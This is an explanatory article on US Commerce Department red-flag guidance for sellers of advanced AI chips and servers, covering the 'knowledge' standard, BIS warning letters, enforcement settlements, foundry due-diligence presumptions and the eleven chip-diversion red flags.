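# Government red-flag guidance for AI chip sellers and cloud providers

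## What red-flag guidance is and the law behind it

Red-flag guidance is advice from a government agency to private firms about red flags, the facts that should make them suspicious of a customer or a sale. In US export control, most of this advice comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of commercial goods and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS wants firms to help it stop diversion, in which a controlled item goes to a different user, use or place from the one the buyer declared. For the chips that train and run large AI models, BIS worries most about diversion to China.

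Suppose a server maker in Texas receives an order from a company in Portugal for 200 servers, each holding eight advanced AI chips. The company registered five months ago and has a single-page website. It wants the servers delivered to a freight forwarder's warehouse outside Lisbon, and it declines the installation included in the price. Its purchasing manager says the machines are for "AI services". The chip rules don't require a license just because the servers are going to Portugal. Plenty of honest startups fit this description, and some have their own engineers to install servers. The seller can ship, ask more questions or refuse the order.

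The seller will probably choose before any official has looked at the sale. When a shipment needs no license, the seller enters the code NLR ("no license required") in its electronic export filing. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the export rules, describes this certification. The government may first learn of the order from that filing. By then the seller has read the emails and heard the buyer decline installation. BIS's *Know your customer guidance* calls industry a "front line of defense", and sales like this one go through hardly any check before the seller's own.

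Chip makers, distributors, cloud providers (firms that rent out computing power remotely) and banks also receive such guidance, though banks began receiving it later than the others. Abdelhady's *BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions* quotes BIS's explanation that banks' responsibilities grew significantly after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and with the US effort to restrict China's military modernization. In November 2023, BIS and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives banks' confidential reports of suspicious activity, issued a joint list of red flags. Banks handle the payment but seldom see the server, and the law firm MassPoint quotes BIS's concession that exporters generally know more than banks about whether the export rules cover an item.

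### How the chip controls work

The rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Part 732*, BIS's guide to them, lists five facts that determine what a seller must do: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing or forwarding freight for a weapons program.

Controlled products have numbered entries on the Commerce Control List, and the seller must first find the right entry for its item. It can ask BIS to classify the product, and BIS must answer, but a seller that picks the wrong entry still needs any license the correct entry requires. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers containing them fall under 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operation rate, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

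A chip shipment needs a license if it is going to a country in one of three groups that BIS labels D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules usually add Macau. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the newest rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand from November 19, 2026, with an exclusion for buyers with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent. BIS picked those five countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there.

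Portugal is in none of these groups, but that settles only the question of destination. BIS warns in its advice on reexports that a seller may still need a license because of the end user or the end use. The preamble to BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restates an existing license requirement for advanced chips going to any entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the warehouse is. The rule also covers data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies, which BIS had treated as outside the EAR since a 2009 advisory opinion, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

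Whether the Lisbon order needs a license therefore depends on facts that the buyer knows and the seller mostly does not. The sale needs a license if the buyer has a parent company in Shenzhen or plans to send the servers there. If the buyer is what it claims to be, the seller can ship without one.

The controls also apply to the hardware after the first delivery. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport, in the older wording of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. The Portuguese company may need a license to resell the servers in Spain, which is a reexport, or to sell them to another firm in Portugal, which is an in-country transfer. Chips that a foundry in Asia makes with US technology can fall under the EAR even if they never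 enter the United States.

### What counts as knowledge

The destination requirement applies regardless of what the seller knew, but many other duties depend on the seller's knowledge. The November 2026 control on data centers applies when the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will serve the barred use. BIS's General Prohibition Ten is broader. It forbids proceeding with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and it covers every item subject to the EAR, listed or not.

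BIS defines "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does. The term includes both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS infers that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids facts. The same definition covers variants such as "reason to know" and "reason to believe".

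A seller can therefore "know" that servers are bound for China even if no one has told it. A manager consciously disregards a fact by reading an email about a client in Shenzhen and filing it away, and willfully avoids one by telling the sales team never to ask where the machines will run. BIS does not specify in the definition whether a "high probability" means 51 percent or 90. When it published a proposed rule on the definition in 2004, it quoted the existing opening words, which are still in force.

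Red flags matter legally because of this definition. BIS says its red-flag guidance neither changes nor interprets the EAR, and an unexplained flag is not in itself a violation. But if the Lisbon servers turn up in Shenzhen, an enforcement official can infer from the forwarder's address and the declined installation that the seller was aware of a high probability of diversion and shipped anyway.

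### The six steps of Supplement No. 3

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, which dates from 1996, sets out in six steps how a firm should behave under the knowledge standard.

1. Decide whether there are red flags. The firm looks for "abnormal circumstances" suggesting that the export may be headed for an improper user, use or place. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers and a request for 120-volt equipment in a 220-volt country. The plain-language version of the guidance adds a check of the government's lists of restricted parties. By late 2025 BIS had numbered 29 flags, and the Lisbon order matches at least three of the oldest: a customer with little business background, a refusal of routine installation, and a freight forwarder as the final destination.

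2. If there are red flags, inquire. The firm now has what BIS calls a duty to check the suspicious circumstances and ask about end use, end user and country of ultimate destination. BIS does not prescribe the questions or the amount of proof. The Texas seller might ask who owns the company, which building the servers will stand in and who will run them.

3. Do not self-blind. A firm must not cut off information that would reach it in the normal course of business, for instance by having its sales force steer customers away from talking about the real end use. Such a policy gives no protection from liability, and BIS would usually count it as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.

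4. Make sure employees can handle red flags. What one employee knows can count as what the company knows, so a salesperson who hears about a Chinese client and mentions it to nobody may still have given the firm knowledge. BIS wants procedures that bring such information to responsible senior officials, and it warns that a firm without them may be blinding itself.

5. Reevaluate everything after the inquiry. If the answers explain or justify the flags, the firm may proceed. A lease on a data center with enough power, plus a contract with an installation firm, would go a long way in the Lisbon case. If the flags remain unexplained and the firm ships, it runs the risk of having had knowledge.

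6. Refrain, or go to BIS and wait. A firm with lasting concerns should drop the sale or submit all the relevant information to BIS, normally in a license application.

Under the second step, if the information that reaches a firm contains no red flag, and no express requirement of the EAR applies, the firm has "no affirmative duty" to inquire, verify or "go behind" what the customer tells it. It may rely on the customer's statements and repeat them in its own export documents. This compromise is central to the scheme. Sellers could not investigate every buyer, so they have to investigate only when something looks odd, and BIS gets those investigations at the firms' expense.

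BIS describes its lists as illustrative and "not all-inclusive", so even if a seller finds none of the numbered flags, an unlisted oddity can still trigger the duty to inquire. A careful smuggler can also avoid raising flags by buying a company with a few years of history, giving it a decent website and accepting the free installation. The Texas seller would then see nothing abnormal, and under the general guidance it could take the buyer's word. BIS's chip-specific guidance of May 2025 narrows that gap somewhat. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, BIS recommends evaluating a customer's incorporation date, address and intended use.

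A firm that is unsure whether it has encountered a red flag can call BIS, but it may get little help. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. With less contact, firms must decide more of the close cases themselves.

### Flags, typologies, lists and rules

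Firms receive several other kinds of notice alongside red flags, and each asks something different of them.

A named-party list identifies particular companies and people. BIS's main one is the Entity List, and in most instances a seller needs a license to send a listed party anything subject to the EAR. Matching names against the list is tedious but needs little judgment unless a customer has a similar name or shares an address with a listed party. BIS also keeps an Unverified List of parties whose bona fides it could not establish in its own checks. Listings affect banks differently from exporters. In guidance to banks, BIS (2024) explains that its end-user restrictions do not by themselves prevent a party from receiving bank services, but it recommends that banks weigh them heavily, so for a bank a listing is closer to a very serious red flag than to a license requirement.

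A typology is a financial-crime body's published description of how a kind of illegal scheme usually works and what traces it leaves. A typology of chip smuggling might describe a new trading company, payments by an unrelated third party, and the onward shipment of the chips. A red flag is a single suspicious fact, such as the unrelated payer. A bank clerk who notices it can use the typology to see why it matters and which other facts to look for.

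Under the "go behind" bargain, a server seller may begin by believing its customer, whereas a binding rule applies whether or not anything looks suspicious. The sharpest contrast is with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which covers the foundries that manufacture chips and the companies that package and test them. Morrison Foerster explains that when a chip's designer is not approved or authorized, these companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip. They can overcome the presumption only by particular routes, which BIS narrowed in November 2026.

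BIS sometimes includes binding rules in its list of red flags. One numbered flag in Supplement No. 3 concerns a chip plant connected to an advanced-chip plant by a bridge, tunnel or other physical link. Unless BIS says otherwise in an advisory opinion, the seller must treat the two buildings as one facility and apply the stricter controls to both. The "express requirement" exception has also widened for advanced chips. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership.

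Whether this kind of guidance works depends partly on how much of the risk judgment it moves from the agency to the firm. A small distributor may have to decide what counts as a "high probability" with access to far less intelligence than the government has. It also depends on whether the guidance is specific enough to act on. The phrase "little or no business background" fits the five-month-old company in Lisbon, but also a good share of the AI industry. A third factor is how quickly the agency updates what it has published. BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January 2025 and announced that May that it would not enforce it, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear whether the parts of the scheme that had codified earlier BIS guidance still applied.

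## How much judgment each kind of notice leaves to the firm

The Texas server maker has only a general list of red flags, so its staff must notice that the Lisbon order looks odd and decide what the oddities mean. Sometimes BIS does part of that work by telling a firm which customer or product to worry about. In July 2024, after American components turned up in Russian missiles and drones, BIS (2024) published guidance that sorts these notices and explains how a firm should respond to each. The table starts with the notice that leaves the firm the most judgment.

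| Notice | Who picks out the suspect | What the firm must do | If the firm ships anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| General red flags | The firm, from its own dealings | Inquire, and resolve any flag first | BIS may infer knowledge, and treats an unresolved flag as an aggravating factor |
| "Supplier list" letter | BIS, whether or not the firm has dealt with the listed parties | Check deals with those parties for red flags and resolve any it finds | The same, with a warning letter on file |
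| Project Guardian request | BIS, which names a party or an item to watch for | Refuse or suspend the order and call the local enforcement office | An aggravating factor, especially because BIS raised the flag |
| "Red flag" letter | BIS, which names one of the firm's existing customers | Find evidence that clears the customer, or else drop the sale or apply for a license | An aggravating factor, especially because BIS raised the flag |
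| "Is informed" letter | BIS, which specifies items, parties, destinations or activities | Apply for a license | A violation |
| Entity List entry | BIS, in public | Apply for a license where the entry requires one | A violation |

The first four notices let the firm decide whether to ship, but an "is informed" letter removes that choice. BIS uses the letter to tell a single company that it needs a license for transactions that might not require one under the published rules. A recipient that ships without the license breaks the rules, even if it has good reasons to trust the customer.

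An Entity List entry does the same to every exporter at once. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* to the electronics company TE Connectivity quotes the legal test for listing, which is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Officials make that judgment, and the exporter has to check the parties to a sale against the list.

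In a Project Guardian request, BIS asks a company or university to watch for a particular buyer, or for anyone inquiring about a particular item, and to hold the order and phone an agent if one appears. Cooperation is voluntary, but BIS offers firms that cooperate credit in any later enforcement case against them, even one about unrelated conduct.

The "red flag" letter is harder to comply with. BIS tells a firm that a customer may have illegally passed on items of the same type the firm previously sold it. To keep selling, the firm should find "affirmative information" that the customer has stopped, and keep records of how it reached that conclusion. The firm could ask for resale records or visit the warehouse, but these checks might not prove that the customer has stopped, since a customer that lied about the first shipment could lie again. Many recipients will presumably drop the customer,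 which may be what BIS wants.

These letters also depend on a trading history. BIS can't send the Texas seller a "red flag" letter about the Lisbon company because the seller has never shipped it anything. A supplier list drawn from customs data is unlikely to include a company that registered five months ago. A Guardian request might work if investigators already had the company's name. Otherwise, the seller has to rely on the general flags and its own judgment to spot a newly formed front company, the kind of buyer that most needs scrutiny.

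Outsiders can't easily tell how much BIS still uses these letters in 2026, because it sends them privately. The clearest public evidence concerns "is informed" letters. The law firm Freshfields notes that Nvidia reported in 2025 that BIS had told it to get a license before exporting its H20 chip to China, and that BIS reportedly issued and then withdrew other such letters on chip design. In a July 2026 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked BIS for every "is informed" letter since May 2025 on whether advanced AI chips need licenses when they go to Chinese-headquartered companies, but her request doesn't establish that any exist. The detailed public evidence on supplier lists and "red flag" letters dates from 2024 and concerns Russia.

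### The letters of 2024

At a BIS conference in March 2024, Matthew Axelrod, then the agency's head of export enforcement, announced that BIS had written to more than 20 American companies over the previous several weeks. Each letter listed more than 600 foreign parties that, according to trade data, had kept selling dual-use goods to Russia. Carlson and Huneke report in *A Whole New National Security Ballgame* that BIS asked the companies to voluntarily stop shipping to these parties. In an earlier round in 2023, BIS had told each company only about specific customers of its own.

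Some recipients wrote back to ask whether they now needed a license to sell to the listed parties. A BIS official told the conference about this with some incredulity, and said the companies should have been thinking about what it meant that the US government had told them these parties were sending components to Russia.

The companies' question was fair, though. In the sample letter it showed at the conference, BIS warned that exporters need a license when they have "knowledge" that goods shipped through third countries are destined for Russia. Whether a recipient needed a license therefore depended on whether the letter itself had given it that knowledge, and the companies could hardly work that out alone.

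The July guidance gave a partial answer, which was milder than the mood at the conference suggested. BIS wrote that a "red flag" letter or a Guardian request amounts to notice of a red flag, which it describes as "knowledge of high probability that a violation may occur". It described a supplier list only as identifying "parties of diversion concern". On that reading, a name on the list of 600 is not itself a red flag, but a company holding the list has to look for red flags in its dealings with those parties. But people were already using the labels loosely. Carlson and Huneke called the 2024 mailings "red flag" letters, and so did the trade press after the guidance came out. A careful compliance officer would probably treat a listed name as a red flag anyway.

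BIS had not published the list of nearly 700 suppliers by July 2024, and a spokesperson declined to say why, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks*. The agency instead urged firms that sell any of 50 high-priority types of goods to screen buyers against the Trade Integrity Project's website, which included many of the same names. The project is an initiative of a UK-based research group.

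Under this arrangement, twenty-odd companies had a government letter, while their competitors had a recommendation to consult a private database, so a listed buyer could approach a competitor that hadn't checked it. Listed companies can also be replaced. Carlson and Huneke ask how a firm should judge a new party that starts handling the same trade as a listed one. The firm has to recognize the new intermediary itself, because BIS has named only the old one.

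### How advice becomes evidence

BIS's red-flag guidance doesn't change the EAR, but a firm that ignores it can face more legal trouble than one that never encountered a red flag. Even if the guidance creates no duty, BIS can use it to argue about what the seller knew, because the EAR defines knowledge broadly.

When BIS publishes a general red flag, it tells every seller that a certain kind of fact matters, such as an unknown installation address, but it must still show that the seller had that fact. A "red flag" letter contains both the fact and the warning, so a firm that receives one will struggle to say it hadn't noticed.

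Carlson and Huneke go furthest, arguing that a company that keeps dealing with a listed party should expect BIS and the Justice Department to treat it as aware of a high probability of diversion, unless it can show otherwise through credible due diligence. They add that the agencies' guidance influences which circumstances officials treat as signs of such awareness, and that prosecutors can prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence.

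Huneke defends the "high probability" standard as old law in Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024). The wording has been in the regulations since 1996, and the same standard governs cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. Under that act, authorities can punish a company that ignored the risk that its agent would pass money to an official, even if the company never knew of a bribe for certain. Huneke also thinks the standard gives firms some relief, because a company that must manage high probabilities can focus on its riskiest customers instead of doing the maximum on all of them.

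Both authors advise companies on compliance, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. But BIS's own table nearly matches their reading, at least for "red flag" letters and Guardian requests.

One objection to this reading is that if a document BIS calls guidance can settle what a firm "knew", BIS can add to firms' duties without asking the public first. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* makes nearly the same point about the three chip documents of May 2025, which it says are not regulations but together establish new standards for knowledge and for industry's due diligence. Nobody outside the government had a formal chance to say that a flag was too vague or would catch too many honest buyers.

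BIS could defend its notices by saying that they only pass on facts, and that the duty not to ignore facts is decades old. That defense is convincing for a letter about one named customer, because a comment period on a tip about a suspected smuggler would be absurd, and a recipient that disagrees can apply for a license. The defense is weaker when BIS announces to everyone a conclusion about a whole class of products or buyers, because that looks much like a rule.

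Formal rulemaking might not give firms much more say, however. BIS usually issues its chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect before BIS collects comments. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) amended the part of the EAR that contains Supplement No. 3 this way. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication, with comments due 60 days later. Morrison Foerster's lawyers found in it a series of "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that had already been serving Chinese companies. A firm that objects to these assertions can submit comments by January 2027, but it has to comply in the meantime.

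### What firms have paid for

BIS invoked the standard in August 2024, a month after the July guidance. BIS (2024) announced that TE Connectivity had agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle 79 alleged violations between 2015 and 2019, involving $1.74 million worth of wires, connectors and scanners. Most of the goods went to Chinese military research bodies on the Entity List, and some went into drones. All of the goods were EAR99 items, the category for goods that are subject to the EAR but not listed on the Commerce Control List.

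In 54 of the 79 charges, BIS alleged that the company acted with "knowledge or reason to know, including awareness of a high probability", but the facts behind those charges were worse than that phrase suggests. A sales director in China had told staff to refer to military customers by number so that compliance officers in the United States wouldn't see the names. Distributors named stand-in companies on the end-use certificates or mixed restricted orders with legitimate ones. In some deals, the salespeople had been told who the real customer was.

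The other 25 charges concerned sensors and did not allege knowledge, because shipping to a listed party without a license is a violation whether or not the exporter knows. One buyer was a Chinese aerodynamics center that its distributor called "Mianyang" for years. When an American account manager visited, the distributor arranged meetings in nearby hotels rather than at the customer's premises. BIS wrote that the company should have known who the buyer was, because distributors had sent its sales staff reports that named the center. The company's screening relied on certificates that the distributor had falsified.

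The distributor accidentally revealed in an email that it had given a false customer name for an earlier order, then asked two TE employees to help hide the real customer's name. One of them reported the request to the compliance department, and TE later disclosed the violations to BIS, which reduced the penalty.

The TE settlement is a weaker precedent for the "high probability" reading than it first appears. BIS charged knowledge where sales staff were deliberately concealing the customers, and did not need to charge it where the company had merely missed the signs. The conduct also ended years before the 2024 letters. The settlement gives little guidance on what counts as knowledge in a harder case, where a seller has two or three ambiguous flags and a polite explanation from the customer, and no one inside the company is lying.

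The main BIS settlements of early 2026 don't help much either. Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, describes three:

- Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment through South Korea to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. Its trade staff had reasoned that assembly in Korea made the machines foreign, using a test from customs law that does not appear in the EAR.
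- Exyte, a German engineering company, agreed to pay $1.5 million over more than 800 items that its Shanghai unit helped transfer within China to a SMIC plant in Beijing. It had reported the matter itself.
- Teledyne FLIR agreed to pay $1 million over several failures. In one of them, an affiliate shipped thermal cameras eight times to an address on the Entity List, after BIS had begun listing addresses without company names.

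On Edwards's account, the companies in these cases had misread binding rules or failed to match a list; none of the cases was about a firm's refusal to act on a "red flag" letter or a suspicious customer profile. In the TE case, screening also missed a buyer entered as "NPU North West Poly Tech University" because the Entity List spelled the name four other ways. Even the notices that leave a firm the least judgment leave it enough to make expensive errors. These penalties are a reason for a compliance department with a limited budget to get classification and list screening right before working through the subtler flags.

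### When BIS judges the product

In May 2025 BIS made a judgment that it would normally leave to firms. Its guidance on Chinese-made AI chips applies General Prohibition Ten, the ban on knowingly dealing in items tied to export violations, to any Chinese chip that meets the performance thresholds in entry 3A090. It names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples.

BIS thinks that advanced Chinese chips are likely to fall under the EAR because they were designed or produced with US technology or software. If so, making them very probably required a BIS license, which BIS believes the makers probably did not get. A company that buys, finances or uses such a chip may then be dealing in the proceeds of a violation. Hughes Hubbard (2025), the law firm where Huneke is a partner, calls the guidance BIS's first of this kind and quotes the agency's notice to "all persons and companies in the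 United States and abroad" that using the chips without authorization could bring penalties up to imprisonment.

An ordinary buyer could not have reached that conclusion alone, because it would have had to know which software Huawei's engineers used and which licenses the factory held. Morrison Foerster's lawyers write that the guidance "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry", and after May 2025 a data center operator can't easily claim ignorance about an Ascend chip. The operator's remaining task is fairly mechanical. It must find out whether it has such chips and, if so, whether the supplier obtained BIS authorization. Hughes Hubbard advises data centers that wish to comply to stop using the chips until they have an answer. BIS made an exception for companies that obtain a chip only to evaluate its technical capabilities.

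The chip guidance creates a presumption about past violations, and General Prohibition Ten still depends on knowledge. As of February 2026, Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* still described the guidance as a presumption. Freshfields likens it to an "is informed" letter addressed to the whole industry, which captures its reach but overstates its legal form. An "is informed" letter creates a license requirement, and breaking it is a violation whatever the recipient believed. The guidance is closer to a "red flag" letter sent to everyone, about a product instead of a customer.

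BIS's certainty that the chips are suspect is useful to an American bank or cloud company, which can avoid them. A company with operations in China must still decide which government's rules to follow, because China's government responded by invoking its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and warned that anyone helping to implement the US measures could face legal consequences there.

The policy statement on AI training that BIS issued the same day left much more to firms' judgment. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller must first judge whether its chips will train models for a customer headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and then whether it has knowledge that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS stated a general concern, and the seller has to predict the use of a model that may not exist yet.

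### When the manufacturer must rebut a presumption

BIS introduced a different arrangement for foundries in January 2025, after Huawei used an intermediary to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. TSMC could see the design and its customer had an ordinary company name, but TSMC was in effect working for Huawei, which was on the Entity List.

Under the foundry due-diligence rule, the presumption that a chip is a controlled data-center chip applies without any red flag. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains that it covers logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with a non-planar transistor design, which takes in a great many chips that have nothing to do with AI. The manufacturer or packager has to show that a particular chip is harmless, and the rule originally gave it three ways to do so:

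1. The chip's designer is on BIS's approved list or counts as "authorized", and attests that the chip falls below the relevant performance threshold.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and verifies the number of transistors.
3. A packaging company that BIS has approved does the packaging and verifies that the count is under the limit, normally 30 billion.

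Checking a transistor count takes an engineer less judgment than a salesperson needs to decide whether a buyer seems odd. The second and third routes let a foundry clear a small designer's chip without deciding whether the designer was honest. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a Korean trade daily, reports that smaller design firms without approved status were the main users of the exceptions. There were 24 approved packagers worldwide, six of them Korean, including Samsung.

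Companies can also get around a limit based on a count. According to 이, the worry was that Chinese investors would set up a disguised company in Southeast Asia and split a design into chips that each stayed under the limit. In November 2026 BIS therefore closed the second and third routes to designers that are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, the three restricted country groups or the five countries newly subject to chip licensing, which include Singapore and Malaysia. Those designers now have only the first route.

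The change gives BIS more control over which designers can use the world's advanced foundries. It also brings back some of the guesswork that the transistor count had removed, because a foundry must now know where its customer's ultimate parent is headquartered to tell which routes are open. Front companies lie about this, so a Chinese-owned designer that registers in a country outside the restricted groups and hides its owner may still appear eligible for the easier routes.

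The industry was able to comment on the original presumption, though late. The rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and the comment period ended on March 14, according to Mondaq. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, filed its comments that day, and part of SIA (2025) covers questions about specific foundry provisions. Users of Huawei chips had no similar chance to comment before BIS published its conclusions about those chips.

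A presumption about what a chip is matters only if that kind of chip needs a license for its destination. The foundry rule had relied on the worldwide license requirement in the January 2025 licensing scheme. In her July 2026 letter, Warren argued that BIS removed that requirement, and with it the presumption's effect, when it stopped enforcing the scheme in May 2025. Miller & Chevalier still listed the foundry rule as in effect in a mid-2026 review, so foundries were following a presumption whose consequences were in dispute. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls anyway. That is true when the foundry has recognized the front company, but the presumption was meant to cover cases where it had not. The November 2026 rule restored a license requirement for Singapore and Malaysia, the two diversion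 routes Warren named.

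## Screening a buyer of AI chips

On May 13, 2025, the day BIS dropped the worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, it gave chip sellers a list of signs that a buyer might be diverting chips. Officials would have reviewed more of the large foreign orders under the scheme, but without it sellers could ship to many countries without a license. The law firm Miller & Chevalier read the day's documents to mean that some exports would look simpler on their face but that the government expected more due diligence from companies.

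BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains eleven red flags, seven due-diligence actions and a page of information that sellers might collect from customers. It adds to the general flags in Supplement No. 3. BIS wrote the list in response to diversion schemes it had identified, but the guidance doesn't describe those schemes or show sellers how the warning signs fit together. BIS also doesn't rank the flags or say how many should stop a sale.

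### What the eleven flags test

The first two flags concern purchase history. Chinese companies could buy advanced AI chips openly until BIS first restricted the chips in October 2022. A customer outside China that placed its first order only after that month, or ordered far more after it, may be buying for a Chinese company.

Flags 3, 4, 7 and 8 concern whether the customer has a real place of business and an online presence. Miller & Chevalier notes that chip makers and distributors will recognize most of these from older guidance on Russia and Iran. Flag 5 applies when the seller doesn't know where the chips will be installed, or can't find out where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Flag 6 is about who receives the shipment, and flag 9 is about the country the purchaser is in. Flag 10 concerns whether the data center can physically run the machines, and flag 11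 concerns whether a buyer that is itself a cloud provider will vouch for its users.

Several of BIS's flags cover customers "domestic or foreign", so the Texas server maker also has to screen a buyer in Ohio. A smuggler can buy the servers inside the United States and export them later.

The table labels each flag by how a seller can usually tell whether it applies. "Own records" means the seller can check the flag from its order paperwork. "Ask or search" means the seller must question the customer or consult public sources. "Judgment" means the seller can collect all the facts and still not know whether the flag applies.

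| Flag | What the seller looks for | What it tests | Grade | How precise the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022 | Purchase history | Ask or search | Clear cutoff date |
| 2 | Customer received some before October 2022 and many more afterwards | Purchase history | Judgment | No figure for a "significant increase" |
| 3 | Home address, and no other site where the chips will run | Address | Ask or search | Exempts quantities fit for personal use, without a number |
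| 4 | "Little to no presence online", or suspicious differences between language versions of the website | Web presence | Judgment | No minimum presence, no example of a suspicious difference |
| 5 | Unknown installation address, or unknown or undisclosed headquarters or ultimate parent | Delivery site and ownership | Ask or search | Clear if the customer won't answer; no standard of proof if it does |
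| 6 | Consignee is a bank, mail center, freight forwarder or other business that wouldn't normally need many AI chips | Delivery site | Judgment | No figure for a "large quantity" |
| 7 | Customer shares an address with a party on a US restricted list, or has a similar one | Address | Ask or search | Clear for an identical address, vague for a "similar" one |
| 8 | End user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Address | Ask or search | Good examples, but no definition of a "unique storefront" |
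| 9 | Purchaser is in a country group that needs a license for these chips | Location | Own records | Clear |
| 10 | Data center doesn't or can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space | Data-center capacity | Ask or search | Clear if nobody confirms; no list of acceptable evidence |
| 11 | Cloud provider doesn't or can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | The buyer's own customers | Ask or search | Clear if nobody confirms; no list of acceptable evidence |

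Flag 9 is the only one that a seller can check entirely from its own paperwork. It is more a reminder that the sale needs a license than a red flag.

A seller's records cover only its own sales, so they can't show a customer's full purchase history. A customer that bought thousands of chips from a competitor in 2021 looks new, and one that has tripled its orders by spreading them over four suppliers looks steady. BIS has asked firms to apply these two flags, but it is better placed to do so because it can search the export filings of every US seller. Those filings may not include servers shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan.

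Flags 10 and 11 depend on whether someone "does not or cannot affirm" a fact. An honest data center would therefore match flag 10 if it took three weeks to reply. Neither flag would apply to a front company that promptly signs whatever the seller sends, at least until the seller checks what it signed against other evidence.

### The flags without a threshold

The three judgment flags are all vaguely worded. Suppose a cloud company bought 64 advanced chips in 2021 and 640 in 2024. This tenfold rise is a "significant increase" in the ordinary sense, but it was also fairly normal growth for an AI company in those years. BIS does not say whether the seller should compare the customer's purchases with its past purchases, with those of similar companies, or with what its business could plausibly use.

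Flag 4 is worse. It doesn't specify how little online presence is suspicious, so a startup with a one-page website and two employees on LinkedIn might or might not qualify. The second half is circular, because BIS tells the seller to look for differences between the English and non-English versions of a website "that raise red flags". An example would have helped. A Chinese-language page that lists a Shenzhen head office missing from the English page is a serious warning, but one with older product photos is not. The seller also needs someone who reads Chinese to tell them apart.

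Flag 6 is easier to use than the other two because BIS names the kinds of consignee it covers. But freight forwarders handle much legitimate trade, and a data center may well ask one to hold the servers until its racks are ready. The seller has to find out whether the forwarder is an intermediate stop or the final address that anyone will disclose.

A compliance officer could set thresholds for a second review, such as any order above 100 servers or any customer whose orders have more than tripled in a year. Staff would then treat similar orders alike, and the company would have a record of its reasoning. But BIS hasn't promised to accept such thresholds, and they could look arbitrary if a shipment of 95 servers ended up in Beijing.

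### Flags that fit honest buyers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, several weeks after the cutoff date in flag 1. Much of the current demand for AI chips dates from that release, so the flag applies to most newer AI cloud firms and many AI developers. Mistral AI in France and xAI in the United States started in 2023, so neither could have received an advanced chip before October 2022.

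An older company that bought advanced chips before the cutoff and then expanded with the rest of the industry matches flag 2. To avoid both flags, a customer must have bought advanced chips before October 2022 and not many more since. Few of a chip seller's most desirable customers meet both conditions.

BIS also counts the same fact twice. Its first due-diligence action is to evaluate the customer's date of incorporation, and it gives "after October 2022" as the example of a date to notice. A company founded in 2024 will nearly always match flag 1 as well, because it did not exist to receive chips earlier. A reviewer who adds up warning signs might count two, when the seller has learned only that the company is young.

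Flag 1 still has some value. A smuggler can buy an old company to get a respectable registration date, but few dormant companies have a record of buying AI chips in 2021, and that record is much harder to fake than a website. The flag should therefore catch most front companies, along with most honest newcomers. That makes it a reasonable cue to ask questions but a poor reason to refuse a sale.

The address flags have the same problem to a lesser degree. Small companies often register at the office of an accountant or a corporate-services firm, which matches flag 8. Hundreds of other companies may be registered at the same office, and if one of them is on the Entity List, all the rest match flag 7. A cloud company may not know its installation address when it orders, since it may want to secure the chips before it signs a lease for data-center space.

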